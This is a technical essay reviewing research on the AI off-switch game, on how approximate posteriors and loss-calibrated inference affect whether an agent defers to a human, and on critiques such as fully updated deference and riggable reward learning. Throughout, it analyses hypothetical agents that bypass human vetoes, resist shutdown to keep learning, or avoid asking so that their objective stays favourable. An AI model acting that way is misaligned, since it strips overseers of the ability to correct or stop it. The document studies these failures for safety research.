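Replacing the last belief with a bell curve would cut the incentive by more than half, because a bell curve understates the rare large loss. Replacing the first belief with a bell curve would create an incentive that shouldn't exist.

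### The experiment with four posteriors

In these versions of the game, the agent starts with a given belief. In *The AI off-switch problem as a signalling game*, Benavoli, Facchini and Zaffalon (2025) instead have the agent learn its belief from data, which lets them compare approximations.

In Benavoli and colleagues' version of the game, the human first sends the agent a message listing pairs of options and which one she prefers in each pair. In their running example, the options are amounts of butter in a risotto. The agent estimates her utility function from these preferences, using the Gaussian-process model of preference learning. It then compares a new option with the status quo, such as her current recipe, and can adopt the new option at once, keep the status quo, or let her decide. Her choices are noisy, both in the message and when she decides. Benavoli and colleagues count any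 failure to defer as disabling the off switch. That is broader than the ordinary meaning, since an agent that keeps the status quo does nothing she would need to stop.

They ran 1,000 simulations. In each, they drew a utility function at random from a Gaussian process, generated 30 noisy preferences from it, and computed the agent's best decision under four versions of the posterior, listed here from cheapest to most expensive:

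- **Point estimate.** The agent keeps only the single most probable utility function. Benavoli and colleagues compare this to training a neural network that outputs one score.
- **Laplace approximation.** The agent uses a bell curve centred on that function.
- **Expectation propagation.** The agent uses a bell curve whose mean and covariance approximate those of the posterior.
- **Skew Gaussian process.** This has the exact form of the posterior, including its asymmetry, but the agent has to draw samples from it to calculate anything.

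With the point estimate, the agent never deferred. Its decisions differed relatively little among the other three posteriors, and those it made with the skew Gaussian process were closest to optimal. Benavoli and colleagues show the percentages only in a chart. They conclude that approximate uncertainty is much better than none.

The result for the point estimate follows from a theorem, so the simulations only confirm it. An agent that is certain of both utilities expects a fallible human to pick the better option with some probability p below 1. Deferring is worth p times the higher utility plus (1 − p) times the lower one, which is always less than the value of taking the better option directly. This holds however much data the agent has and however accurate its estimate is.

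This is a serious problem for agents that rely on a single reward model, which gives each response one score. An agent that treated that score as certain and knew that people make mistakes would never have a reason to wait for them. A collapsed ensemble creates nearly the same problem.

### Why the three approximations gave similar decisions

*A unified framework for closed-form nonparametric regression, classification, preference and mixed problems* found that Laplace and expectation propagation both fitted the exact posterior poorly. In this experiment, the agent made similar choices with either approximation as with the exact posterior, which is evidence that not every error in a posterior changes what the agent does.

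One reason is that the agent chooses among only three options, so an error in the posterior matters only if it changes which option looks best. In the example with the noisy human, the exact standard deviation was 2, and the agent stopped waiting only when the standard deviation fell below 1.07. An approximation could understate it by 40%, giving 1.2, without changing the decision.

Even errors that change the decision often do little harm. If the exact standard deviation is 1.2 and the agent uses 1, it wrongly bypasses the human, but the incentive it ignores is only about 0.04. An error matters much only if it is large or leads the agent to overlook a large possible loss.

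According to *Skew Gaussian Processes for Classification* (2020), Laplace's approximation can put too much probability on one side of the posterior's peak, while expectation propagation aims to match the mean and variance and usually covers the posterior better. When the agent's belief is Gaussian, the value of deferring depends only on the means, variances and covariance of the two utilities. An approximation that gets these about right will usually lead to the right decision unless the posterior's asymmetry matters.

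But the experiment measured how often the agent chose each option, not whether the different posteriors led to the same choice in the same simulation. Suppose two methods each defer in 400 of 1,000 simulations. They could defer in the same 400 or in completely different ones. The chart also doesn't show how much utility was lost through wrong decisions. Recording all four decisions for each simulation, along with the exact value of each decision, would answer both questions.

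### What the experiment did not test

**Several peaks.** For fixed settings of the model, the experiment's posterior had only one peak, for the same reason as in Bıyık and colleagues' setup. The desk-clearing robot's error therefore could not occur.

**High dimensions.** The simulated utilities appear to be smooth functions of a few quantities at most, so 30 comparisons reveal a lot about them. Agents with many unknown quantities often use cruder methods, such as mean-field inference, which the experiment did not include. In Phan and colleagues' problem with 50 arms, mean-field inference shrank the typical variance by a factor of about 200. Shrinking the variance of U by the same factor in the noisy-human example would reduce the standard deviation from 2 to 0.14, and the agent starts to bypass the human once it falls below 1.07.

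**Repeated play.** The game ends after one decision, so a bad decision can't deprive the agent of later evidence. In a longer game, an agent that bypasses the human doesn't learn her verdict, and its belief may stay too narrow, much as the overconfident Thompson sampler kept avoiding the better arm. Small differences between posteriors could then grow. *Preferential Bayesian optimisation with Skew Gaussian Processes* has evidence of this from a related task, in which an algorithm searches for the best option by repeatedly choosing options to compare. The exact posterior consistently led to faster progress than Laplace's approximation, though nobody could stop the algorithm in that task.

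Repetition could also strengthen the incentive to wait. In the example with a standard deviation of 1, a veto would lower the agent's estimate of U from 1 to 0.08. The agent would still favor the action, but a second independent veto of the same action would push the estimate below zero. If the agent expects to face the same decision again, waiting also has value for later decisions, which the one-shot calculation leaves out.

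Others have begun to study longer games. In *The Oversight Game* (2025), the agent decides at every step whether to act or ask, while the human decides whether to trust or oversee it. She can't override an action the agent takes without asking. *A Contextual-Bandit Oversight Game with Two-Sided Informational Asymmetry* (2026) points out that both players have full information in that game, so the agent already knows her preferences. In its own version, only the human knows what she wants, and only the agent knows how good its proposals are. Playing a game of this kind with each of the four posteriors would show whether their small differences persist or grow.

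A longer game could also give the agent other ways to learn. In the game Hadfield-Menell and colleagues study, the human is the agent's only source of information. They warn that with another source, the agent might disable the switch, learn what it needs and only then decide.

### Mistakes produced by forced choices

The agent's incentive to wait also depends on how error-prone the human appears to be. *Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities* (2025), a follow-up by the same three researchers, shows that a perfectly consistent person can look error-prone because of the questions people ask her.

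Suppose she cares about comfort and price but has no fixed rate for trading them off. One hotel is 3 units better than another on comfort and 2 units worse on price. If she has to pick one on a questionnaire, she weighs the two criteria on the spot. Her weight on comfort averages 0.5, with a standard deviation of 0.1, and the rest goes on price. She picks the more comfortable hotel whenever her weight on comfort exceeds 0.4, which is about 84% of the time. The other 16% of her choices look like mistakes. If the first hotel were better on both criteria, she would pick it every time.

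An agent that treats these reversals as errors will trust her veto less than it should. If it also relies on a point estimate, it will never defer to her. Benavoli and colleagues propose letting people answer that they can't compare two options, and having the agent learn several utility functions instead of one. They prove that waiting for a rational human is then never worse than the alternatives, as in the original game. They argue that the usual way of training language models on human preferences has the same flaw, because it forces people to pick one of two responses. They don't measure how much of the apparent noise in such data comes from forced choices.

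Their main result doesn't require random noise. They also consider a human who can't distinguish two options whose utilities differ by less than some limit. An agent that is certain of her utilities has no reason to defer to her about such pairs, because she can't tell which option is better.

### When messages are costly

Benavoli and colleagues also add a penalty for communication, proportional to the length of the message. The human has already sent her preferences when the agent decides, so the penalty for that message lowers the value of all three options equally, and only the extra exchange needed to defer affects the choice. The agent should defer if the incentive to wait, calculated without the penalty, is at least as large as the expected penalty for that exchange.

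This changes the result for an agent that is certain of the human's utilities. If the human never errs and messages lose no utility, the agent is indifferent between deferring and taking the better option itself. If messages lose any utility at all, the agent never defers, even to a human who never errs. A nearly certain agent behaves the same way, like the one with a standard deviation of 0.5 that would not give up 0.01 of utility to wait.

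Benavoli and colleagues conclude that a human who wants to stay in control should not penalize messages. That would help an overconfident agent whose human rarely errs, because the incentive to wait would still be positive. It would not help in the noisy-human example, where the agent with a standard deviation of 1 bypassed the human even though waiting carried no penalty. Interruptions also take time, and an agent that ignored this while working for a human who never errs would propose every action it doubted even slightly.

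The size of the cost is also hard to determine. Comparisons show which option a person prefers, but not how much utility a minute of her time is worth. Benavoli and colleagues set the cost to a fraction of the absolute utility of the status quo, but that number depends on where the utility scale has its zero, which the comparisons don't determine either.

### The cost of too much uncertainty

A designer might guard against narrow beliefs by making the agent's belief wider than the evidence warrants. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues tested this in a setting where a designer builds an agent for an unknown customer. The designer knows how the value of the agent's action varies across customers, and the agent gets a noisy signal of its value to this customer. The designer can make the agent's belief as wide as they like by telling the agent that the signal is noisier than it is.

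Widening the belief always strengthened the agent's incentive to wait. But the average value to the customer was highest when the agent's standard deviation equalled that of the true posterior, and it fell as the belief widened further. This is unsurprising, because decisions based on the correct posterior have the highest expected utility by definition. The loss was larger when the agent had more actions to choose from, which is the more useful finding.

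When there is only one action, the loss from waiting too often is limited. If the exact standard deviation is 0.5 in the noisy-human example, the agent should act at once, and waiting loses 0.126. Needless waiting with this human can never lose more than 0.17 per decision, not counting the interruption itself, because her noise has a standard deviation of 1 and she is likely to err only when little is at stake. The loss from wrongly bypassing her has no such limit, and would be about 3.5 with a mean of 1 and an exact standard deviation of 10. For a single action, then, a designer who can't get the spread exactly right should usually prefer to make it too wide, unless the human is as unreliable as the toddler or interruptions cause large losses.

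When several actions are possible, an agent that gives its evidence too little weight can propose the wrong one. Suppose customers value a booking at an Italian restaurant at 0.5 on average and one at a Thai restaurant at 0, each with a variance of 1. One customer's past behaviour gives a signal of 2 for Thai food, with a noise variance of 1. The exact posterior mean for the Thai booking is half the signal, or 1, which makes it the better choice. If the designer tells the agent that the noise variance is 9, the agent values the Thai booking at only 0.2 and proposes the Italian one.

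The customer's veto can protect her from a bad Italian booking, but it can't get her a Thai booking that the agent didn't propose. Even if she never makes a mistake, the Italian proposal is worth 0.70 to her on average, whereas the Thai one would have been worth 1.03.

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues conclude that an overconfident agent will be hard to correct and an underconfident one will be ineffective. Their measure of value counts only the customer's utility from the action, not any separate benefit of keeping the agent under control. A designer who valued control for its own sake could accept some loss of that utility to give the agent a stronger incentive to wait. Benavoli and colleagues suggest looking for priors that favour deferring in high-stakes applications. A prior that made the agent less certain only about potentially harmful actions could leave its choice of restaurant unchanged,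 but the designer would need to know in advance which actions those are.

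## Approximate inference fitted to the decision

A designer can keep an approximation that takes little compute and change the criterion for fitting it, instead of widening the agent's belief. Lacoste-Julien, Huszár and Ghahramani (2011), in *Approximate inference for the loss-calibrated Bayesian*, proposed fitting the approximation to the decision it will be used to make, which they call loss calibration. They assume that the loss from each action in each state of the world is known, but an assistant is unsure of the losses themselves.

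### Close overall but wrong about the decision

Their example is a nuclear power plant whose operator has to infer its temperature. Shutting the plant down causes a moderate loss, while keeping it running causes a huge loss if the temperature is above a critical point. The posterior has a large peak at safe temperatures and a small one near the critical point.

Lacoste-Julien and colleagues give no numbers, so the numbers here are invented. Suppose the posterior puts 95% of its probability on a bell curve centred on 300 degrees and 5% on one centred on 330, both with a standard deviation of 5. The critical temperature is 320. A meltdown loses 100 and a shutdown loses 3, so the operator should shut down if the chance that the temperature is above 320 exceeds 3%.

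| Belief | Chance of being above 320 | Choice | True expected loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exact posterior | 4.9% | shut down | 3 |
| Gaussian on the main peak | 0.003% | keep running | 4.9 |
| Gaussian with matched mean and variance | 1.2% | keep running | 4.9 |
| Gaussian with the same mean and a standard deviation of 12 | 6.2% | shut down | 3 |

The matched Gaussian has the lowest mass-covering divergence of any Gaussian, yet it puts too little probability above 320. The last Gaussian describes the temperature less well but leads to the right decision. Infinitely many others would too, because the decision depends only on whether the belief puts more or less than 3% probability above 320.

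Lacoste-Julien and colleagues therefore judge an approximation q by the extra loss it causes:

excess loss = R_p(h_q) − R_p(h_p)

R_p(h) is the expected loss of action h under the exact posterior p, h_q is the best action under q, and h_p is the best action under p. The excess loss R_p(h_q) − R_p(h_p) equals the Kullback–Leibler divergence KL(p, q) when the action is to report a probability distribution and the loss is the negative logarithm of the probability that distribution gives to the truth.

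### Putting utility into the fit

Computing the excess loss requires expected losses under the exact posterior, which are what the agent can't compute. Lacoste-Julien and colleagues maximize a lower bound on expected utility instead. They first turn losses into positive utilities, U(θ, h) = M − L(θ, h), where θ is the unknown state, L is the loss and M is a constant larger than any loss. For any q that gives no probability to states that p rules out,

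log E_p[U(θ, h)] ≥ E_q[log U(θ, h)] − KL(q, p)

The left side is the logarithm of the action's true expected utility. On the right, KL(q, p) is the divergence that ordinary variational inference minimizes, and it keeps q near the posterior. The other term is higher when q puts its probability on states in which action h turns out well. The algorithm alternates between two steps:

1. Hold the action h fixed and fit q. This amounts to minimizing KL(q, p̃), where p̃ is the posterior multiplied by the utility of h in each state and rescaled.
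2. Hold q fixed and choose the action with the highest E_q[log U(θ, h)]. A simpler version chooses the action with the lowest expected loss under q.

The procedure stops when the action no longer changes, which usually took fewer than five rounds in the experiments. If q can match p̃ exactly, the true expected utility of the action never falls from one round to the next. If q comes from a restricted family, only the bound is sure to improve.

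The constant M controls how strongly the utilities affect the fit. When M is very large, U is almost the same in every state and the method reduces to ordinary variational inference. Kuśmierczyk, Sakaya and Klami (2019), in *Variational Bayesian Decision-making for Continuous Utilities*, point out that adding a constant to every utility leaves the best decision unchanged but changes the fit. The utilities affect the fit most when the lowest possible utility is zero.

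### Small gains in experiments

Lacoste-Julien and colleagues tested the method on yes/no classification, using 100 simulated data sets with 15 training points each. The loss for a false negative was always 1, and they varied the loss for a false positive. They compared a Laplace approximation calibrated to these losses with the plain Laplace approximation and expectation propagation, which both ignore the losses. A score of 0 means decisions as good as the exact posterior's, and 1 means always making the opposite decision.

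| Loss for a false positive | Laplace | Calibrated Laplace | Expectation propagation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.00 | 0.0009 | 0.0009 | 0.0005 |
| 0.38 | 0.0025 | 0.0022 | 0.0020 |
| 0.19 | 0.0099 | 0.0084 | 0.0011 |
| 0.05 | 0.1891 | 0.1890 | 0.0033 |

Calibration helped a little when the losses were moderately unequal. In the last row, where Laplace did worst, calibration barely helped, while expectation propagation removed 98% of the excess loss. Calibration sometimes made decisions slightly worse when the test points came from a different range than the training points.

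The 2019 version, by Kuśmierczyk and colleagues, handles numerical decisions, such as what estimate to report, whereas the original algorithm compares a short list of actions. The new method estimates the utility term by sampling and adjusts the decision and the approximation together. It reduced the expected loss by 1% on a small standard data set about the effects of coaching in eight schools. On a data set of how often 1,000 users had listened to 100 artists, it reduced the loss by 1 to 4%, and fitting took about ten times as long as with ordinary variational inference.

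*Loss-calibrated expectation propagation for approximate Bayesian decision-making* (Morais and Pillow, 2022) instead calibrates expectation propagation, by treating the utility as one more piece of evidence. In the paper's own power-plant example, ordinary variational inference, calibrated variational inference and ordinary expectation propagation all missed the small peak and left the plant running. Only calibrated expectation propagation shut it down. Calibrated variational inference, the original form of calibration, can therefore fail on the kind of problem that motivated it.

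Their simulated classification tests showed no significant gain from calibrating either method. In one typical setting, calibration changed the normalized excess loss from 0.05651 to 0.05653 for variational inference and from 0.00010 to 0.00006 for expectation propagation. With or without calibration, the loss was several hundred times lower for expectation propagation. These results suggest that a better approximation, where it is computationally feasible, helps much more than calibration, although *Amortized Bayesian Experimental Design for Decision-Making* (2024) calls loss-calibrated inference an effective solution to the problem of decisions based on approximate posteriors.

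### Correcting the decision afterwards

Loss calibration also requires refitting the approximation whenever the losses change. In *Correcting Predictions for Approximate Bayesian Inference* (2019), Kuśmierczyk, Sakaya and Klami call the gains from loss calibration "typically meagre" and leave the approximation unchanged. They train a small neural network that takes 20 quantiles of the approximation's predicted distribution and outputs a decision. Training compares these decisions with what actually happened.

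On the music data, this reduced the loss by 7 to 24% when the loss was proportional to the size of the error, whether or not overestimates and underestimates were weighted equally. It did not improve results for squared error. In another test, variational inference failed badly in three of ten runs, but the network still made nearly optimal decisions in all three. A flexible network can learn to ignore the model, so the researchers penalize it for moving away from the decision that is best under the approximation.

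Vadera, Ghosh and colleagues (2021), in *Post-hoc loss-calibration for Bayesian neural networks*, instead correct the predicted probabilities, without using observed outcomes. They apply the utility-weighted fit to the approximate predictions, with a divergence term that keeps the corrected probabilities near the original ones. In a simple simulated task, this lowered the average loss from 0.019 to 0.016 for variational inference, and by similar or smaller amounts for two other methods. The standard deviation across the ten data sets was about 0.01.

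One of their experiments resembles the choice between acting and asking. An image classifier could either name the object or refer the image to an oracle that knew the answer. At every referral loss they tried, the corrected classifier had a lower average loss than the uncorrected one and was more accurate on the images it classified itself.

Their formula doesn't guarantee this, though, because the correction favours the classifier's current choice. Suppose a wrong label loses 1, a referral loses 0.2, and the classifier is 70% sure of a label. It should refer the image, since labelling it has an expected loss of 0.3. If the correction starts from the label, the formula raises the classifier's confidence to about 86%, and it labels the image instead. If the correction starts from a referral, the confidence stays at 70%, because a referral loses the same amount whatever the object is, and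 the classifier refers the image. In the experiments, a single network learned the corrections for many images at once, which may have weakened this effect.

### When the objective is what the agent doesn't know

For an assistant, the unknown state θ is the principal's objective. Loss calibration is still possible, because the agent can calculate what each action would be worth under each candidate objective without knowing which one is right. But the utility term averages over q, the belief that the agent is trying to fit, so an objective that q leaves out adds nothing to that term.

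None of the experiments above involved a principal with an unknown objective. As an illustration, the calculations below apply the published formulas to the desk-clearing robot, but the results are not themselves published. The robot can clear the desk, ask first at a loss of 0.1, or leave the desk alone.

| Action | Owner wants a tidy desk (70%) | Owner laid out the papers on purpose (30%) | Expected result |
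|---|---|---|---|
| Clear | 1 | −4 | −0.5 |
| Ask | 0.9 | −0.1 | 0.6 |
| Leave alone | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Asking is better than clearing whenever the deliberate layout has a probability above 2.5%, because it avoids a loss of 4 and costs 0.1.

In the first case, q can give the two objectives any probabilities. The method needs positive utilities, so we add 5 to every entry. The robot starts out certain that the owner wants a tidy desk, so it intends to clear. Step 1 multiplies each exact probability by the utility of clearing, which gives 0.7 × 6 = 4.2 for tidiness and 0.3 × 1 = 0.3 for the layout. Rescaled to sum to 1, these give the layout a probability of about 7%, which is enough for the robot to switch to asking. The next fit raises that probability to 26%.

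| Constant added | Starting choice | Probability of the deliberate layout, fit by fit | Final choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | clear | 7%, then 26% | ask |
| 4 | clear | 0% | clear |
| 4 | leave alone | 30%, then 25% | ask |

The fit restores the neglected outcome in the first row because step 1 uses the exact probability of 30%. Ordinary variational inference with the same freedom would have found the 30% directly, so the improvement is not due to calibration.

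Calibration is strongest with a constant of 4, but clearing then has a utility of zero if the papers are deliberate. The fit therefore gives a deliberate layout no probability, and the robot never reconsiders. Running the algorithm once from each action and keeping the result with the highest bound would solve this, because asking scores log 4.6 and clearing scores log 3.5. This is easy with three actions but not with millions.

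### One peak can't justify a question

Loss calibration is meant for the harder case, where q can't match the posterior. If q has to be a single Gaussian, the realistic candidates are again a narrow Gaussian on each peak. With a constant of 4, the one on the tidiness peak scores log(0.7 × 5) = log 3.5 if the robot clears the desk. The one on the deliberate-layout peak scores log(0.3 × 4) = log 1.2 if the robot leaves the desk alone. The calibrated robot therefore keeps the same peak as the uncalibrated one and clears the desk.

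Higher stakes don't change the result. If clearing deliberate papers were worth −40, the constant would have to rise to 40, and we would compare 0.7 × 41 = 28.7 with 0.3 × 40 = 12. The better outcome still has the larger product, because the bound is higher for a belief under which the chosen action is likely to go well. This may be why calibrated variational inference missed the small peak in Morais and Pillow's power-plant example.

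Even if the fit did move to the other peak, the robot would leave the desk alone without asking, because a question seems worthless under a fit to either peak. The matched Gaussian would make the robot ask, with an excess loss of zero, so the original criterion favours it. But the bound that replaces this criterion in practice rules the matched Gaussian out, because the utility term can't make up for that Gaussian's divergence of about 120.

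The result also depends on a constant that the designer has to choose, because nobody can learn it from the owner's choices. Adding 8 to the value of all three actions under only the deliberate-layout objective would change neither the owner's choices nor the best action under the exact posterior. But the peak for the layout would then score log(0.3 × 12) = log 3.6, slightly more than log 3.5, so the robot would leave the desk alone instead of clearing it.

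### Starting from a belief that has already lost the outcome

So far, the robot could look up the exact probability of the deliberate layout, at least relative to that of tidiness. A method that corrects an existing approximation, such as Vadera and colleagues', can use only the approximate probability. Suppose this is 0.1% instead of 30%. With a constant of 5, the corrected probability is 0.02% if the robot starts from clearing, and at most 0.1% if it starts from either of the other actions. All of these are below 2.5%, so the robot clears the desk.

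Plummer (2026), in *Decision-Sufficient Posterior Approximation*, measures how hard such a belief is to repair by its "repair radius", the smallest divergence KL(Q, Q₀) between the starting belief Q₀ and any belief Q that leads to an acceptable action. For a guess between two classes where both mistakes have equal losses, the radius is the divergence between an even split and the starting probabilities. It grows without limit as the starting probability of the right class goes to zero.

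In the robot example, Q must assign the deliberate layout a probability of at least 2.5%. The repair radius is 0.008 if the starting belief assigns that layout 1%, 0.057 if it assigns 0.1%, and 0.23 if it assigns one in a million. A very small probability is therefore fairly easy to repair, while a probability of zero makes the radius infinite. But in Plummer's framework, the exact posterior determines which actions are acceptable, so an agent that has only its approximation can't tell that its belief needs repair.

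Reusing a calibrated belief can also make the bad outcome look too unlikely again. *When Is Generalized Bayes Bayesian?* (2026) separates a belief posterior, which represents beliefs about uncertain outcomes, from a decision posterior, which is a randomized rule for acting. A belief weighted by utility combines the two. Suppose the robot starts with the correct 30% probability that the layout is deliberate, adds 5 to every utility, and uses each fit as the prior for the next. While it intends to ask, each fit lowers the odds of a deliberate layout by about 17%. After 16 fits with no new evidence, the probability is below 2.5%, and the robot clears the desk. To avoid this, it would have to keep an unweighted belief for learning and for working out what a question is worth.

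### Calibration without a single known loss

Some recent work drops the assumption of a single known loss. *Calibration through the Lens of Indistinguishability* (2025) measures a predictor's error by the most that anyone could lose by trusting it, over all decisions with bounded payoffs. *Dimension-Free Decision Calibration for Nonlinear Loss Functions* (2025) requires accurate estimates of expected loss across a class of losses and decision rules. These standards suit predictions such as weather forecasts, whose users each know their own losses. An assistant would have to predict the principal's utility, and checking those predictions would require cases in which that utility is known.

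In such cases, the decision network of Kuśmierczyk and colleagues would also be more promising than calibrating the fit, because observed outcomes can reveal an objective the approximation has dropped. If 30% of owners object after the robot clears their desks, a network trained on their reactions could learn to ask first, but only after the robot had disturbed some owners' papers. Asking a random sample of owners beforehand, much like forced exploration, would provide the same evidence without that disturbance.

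## Whether an exact posterior would have asked and deferred

A better approximation helps only if exact inference would have led to a better decision. Exact inference would have done so in most of the examples so far, because they isolate the effect of the approximation. But an agent with an exact posterior can still skip a useful question or bypass a person who tries to stop it. This can happen when the agent has plenty of evidence, when its model of the person is wrong, or when waiting actually loses utility in the game.

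### Exact posteriors also narrow

In the off-switch example with the noisy human, the agent deferred when its belief about the value of its action had a mean of 1 and a standard deviation of 2. Suppose it now observes the human's past behaviour, and each observation measures that value with a noise variance of 4. After n observations, the exact posterior variance is 4/(n + 1). If the mean stays at 1, the standard deviation falls to 1.41, 1.15 and 1.00 after one, two and three observations. The agent stops deferring below about 1.07, so it bypasses the human after the third observation. An agent that wrongly halved its standard deviation at the start would bypass the human before making any observations.

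Critics of assistance games call this the problem of fully updated deference. *CHAI, Assistance Games, And Fully-Updated Deference* (2022) explains it and includes an exchange between Eliezer Yudkowsky and Stuart Russell. Yudkowsky's organization, the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, raised the problem. Russell co-authored the off-switch game and founded the Center for Human-Compatible AI (CHAI) at Berkeley.

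In the post's example, an agent thinks people are equally likely to want blue paperclips, red paperclips or yellow staples. It starts making blue paperclips, and its programmer lunges for the off switch. That is strong evidence that people don't want blue paperclips, but the agent still has to choose what to do next. The values below are invented for illustration.

| Option | Expected value by the agent's belief |
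|---|---|
| Guess between the two remaining theories | 0.5 × 10 = 5 |
| Allow the shutdown and let people pursue their goals without it | 6 |
| Prevent the shutdown, find out which theory is right, then act on it | 10 − 1 = 9 |

An agent that is uncertain about its objective does better to accept shutdown than to guess, but better still to learn more about the objective first. Yudkowsky adds that the agent doesn't have to become certain before it resists shutdown. It stops investigating when it expects that no further evidence will settle its remaining uncertainty, and it can foresee that point and resist shutdown long before reaching it.

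The standard reply is that if the prior includes the true objective and the agent interprets the evidence correctly, its confidence is justified, and resisting shutdown has the highest expected value for the people involved. *The Veto Variable* cites a related result by Milli and colleagues, who found that when a person isn't perfectly rational, an agent that acts on the person's underlying preferences can do better than one that follows literal instructions.

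Russell objects that the paperclip agent is certain of something badly wrong, which could happen only if its prior gave zero probability to every other objective. He adds that staying on to observe is itself an action. He sees no problem if that action is guaranteed to be harmless, but if it might do harm, for example by using scarce resources, the agent has a reason to propose it first. Yudkowsky answers that any learning rule people can currently state would settle on an average objective far from what people value, even after using all the useful evidence.

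According to the post, the crux is whether the agent's model of what people want can end up wrong in a way that nobody can correct. That dispute is about the prior and how evidence is interpreted, not how well the agent computes its posterior. Designers want an off switch largely to protect against mistakes in the model, and exact inference from a mistaken model doesn't provide that protection.

### How far new evidence can reopen a belief

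On AI safety forums, some defenders of the Bayesian approach argue that such an agent always stays open to correction, because evidence made it confident and equally strong contrary evidence will undo that confidence. They suggest that about 30 bits of contrary evidence, or odds of a billion to one, should also lead the agent to look for hypotheses it hadn't considered. Critics reply that correction has to keep working even when the designers have made a mistake, and that it will stop working after enough updates.

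The defenders are right if the true objective has a positive probability and each new answer is independent evidence. In the train example, every answer shifted the odds by a factor of 4, so 15 contrary answers would overcome odds of a billion to one.

But a person's answers are rarely independent. Suppose the agent is a billion to one sure that an action is good, but allows a 1% chance that the person has misunderstood the action and will veto it every time even if it is good. The vetoes are then at most 100 times as likely if the action is bad as if it is good, so however many the agent receives, its odds can't fall below ten million to one. Those odds come from the exact posterior, and the agent may be right, but the person can't change its mind by repeating her veto.

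Bayes' rule doesn't add new hypotheses either; exact updating only moves probability among the objectives already in the prior, as with the particle lists. A prior over every computable objective would avoid this in principle, but nobody can compute with it. An agent that adds objectives when the existing ones fit badly therefore departs from exact inference on its original prior, and does better here by doing so.

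### A wrong model of the person

Suppose an agent asks its user ten times to approve a certain kind of action, and she approves every time. The agent assumes that she approves a good action with probability 0.9 and a bad one with probability 0.1. In fact, those probabilities hold only when she reads the request, and 80% of the time she clicks "approve" without reading. She therefore approves good actions with probability 0.98 and bad ones with probability 0.82.

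| | Agent's model | Correct model |
|---|---|---|
| Likelihood ratio of one approval | 0.9 / 0.1 = 9 | 0.98 / 0.82 ≈ 1.2 |
| Odds after ten approvals, starting from even | about 3.5 billion to 1 | about 6 to 1 |
| Probability that the action is good | almost 100% | 86% |

If a good action is worth +1 and a bad one −10, acting has a true expected value of about −0.58. A question that the user reads carefully and answers correctly would be worth 0.86 before any penalty for asking, but the agent expects to gain almost nothing from it. As with the wrong noise level in the train example, better inference wouldn't correct the mistake.

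Errors in the reward model have a similar effect. Carey (2017), in *Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework*, constructs scenarios in which a programmer's error in the set of possible reward functions removes the agent's incentive to follow shutdown commands. (CIRL, or cooperative inverse reinforcement learning, is the original name for an assistance game.)

*Human Control* (2023) lists conditions under which such an agent would obey a shutdown request:

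- the agent can infer the person's values from what it observes
- it can control whether it shuts down
- the person never asks for a shutdown when carrying on would be better
- the agent knows everything the person has observed that bears on the request

The paper notes that its guarantees hold only in restricted circumstances and gives an example of an agent that obstructs the person. The first and last conditions are strong. An assistant rarely knows everything its user has seen, and if it could work out exactly what she values, it would have little need to ask.

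### When asking would change the objective

An agent can predict every answer perfectly and still avoid asking, if the designer has defined its objective badly. *Pitfalls of learning a reward function online* (Armstrong, Leike and colleagues, 2020) illustrates this with a child who asks a parent whether to become a banker or a doctor. In the paper's grid world, the agent can go one step north to collect money, worth 10 if banking is the right career, or one step south to a stethoscope, worth 1 if medicine is right. Each step subtracts 0.1 from the reward.

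The agent learns which career is right by entering either parent's square. Until then, its learning rule treats the two careers as equally likely. In one version, the agent knows that both parents would say "doctor". The table compares three plans.

| Plan | Value under the agent's learning rule | True reward |
|---|---|---|
| Go straight to the money | 0.5 × 10 − 0.1 = 4.9 | −0.1 |
| Ask the father, then get the stethoscope | 1 − 0.3 = 0.7 | 0.7 |
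| Go straight to the stethoscope | 0.5 × 1 − 0.1 = 0.4 | 0.9 |

The agent pursues money and never asks, because asking would commit it to the less rewarding career. It scores higher by its own rule if it stays formally uncertain.

An exact posterior would already give medicine a probability of 100% rather than 50%, because the agent knows what the answer would be. If an agent updates by Bayes' rule, the probability it expects to hold, on average, after hearing an answer equals its current probability. Here the agent instead expects the probability of medicine to rise from 50% to 100%. Armstrong and colleagues call a learning process riggable if the agent's actions can change the expected result in this way.

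Riggable learning can also produce pointless questions. If the mother would say "banker" and the father "doctor", the agent walks to the mother before collecting the money and earns a reward of 9.5, when going straight to the money would have earned 9.9. The agent already knows what she will say, but its learning rule counts her answer only after the agent has visited her.

When the four combinations of answers are equally likely, the agent can't bias the expected result, so the process isn't riggable. But the agent can still choose whose answer counts, and it asks the father because he is closer. If the mother's answer is the correct one, this plan earns 2.45 on average, although the agent's rule gives it a value of 5.2. An agent that knew to ask the mother would earn 5.0.

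Armstrong and colleagues remedy this by defining the right career as whatever the agent would have heard if it had followed a fixed default policy, which here is to go straight to the mother. The agent's actual choices can then reveal the answer but not change it. When both parents would say "doctor", the agent still doesn't ask, but only because it already knows the answer. It goes directly to the stethoscope and earns 0.9.

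For a real assistant, the designer would have to specify the default policy and define what counts as asking. Armstrong and colleagues also warn that a learning process that people can modify while it runs will almost certainly be riggable, so a designer who wants to be able to correct the learning rule later can't rely on this remedy alone.

### When each side knows something the other doesn't

In the basic off-switch game, the human knows everything relevant to the decision. In *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game*, Garber, Subramani and colleagues (2025) let the human and the agent each have private information, and find that the agent can then have a reason to bypass even a perfectly rational human.

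In their main example, the human wants the agent to delete some files. She knows whether her computer runs version 1.0 or 2.0 of its operating system. The agent doesn't, but it knows whether the code it has written is legacy code, made for 1.0, or modern code, made for 2.0. All four combinations are equally likely. Running the code has these values, and not running it is worth 0:

| | Legacy code | Modern code |
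|---|---|---|
| Version 1.0 | +3 | −5 |
| Version 2.0 | −1 | +5 |

If the agent always waits, the human can't tell which code it has. On version 1.0, letting it run is worth −1 on average, so she stops it. On version 2.0, letting it run is worth +2, so she allows it. The overall expected value is 1.

The agent does better if it runs legacy code immediately and waits only when it has modern code. Legacy code is worth +1 on average. With modern code, the human stops it on 1.0 and allows it on 2.0, for an average of 2.5. This policy averages 1.75 overall, the highest possible without communication. Both players have correct beliefs and want the same outcome, so better inference wouldn't make the agent wait with legacy code.

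Telling the human which code the agent has would help more. She could then allow only the two good combinations, for an expected value of 2, and the agent could always wait. Garber and colleagues prove that always waiting is optimal whenever the agent can communicate everything it has observed. But they prove that adding a limited communication channel can make the agent wait less often.

Giving the human more information can also make the agent defer less. In a variant with three versions of the operating system, the agent always waits if the human sees only the first digit of the version number. If she sees the whole number, the agent runs one type of code without asking, and the expected value rises from 1 to 1.33. With the extra information, they can run the code in a better set of cases, but only if the agent acts without asking her in some of them.

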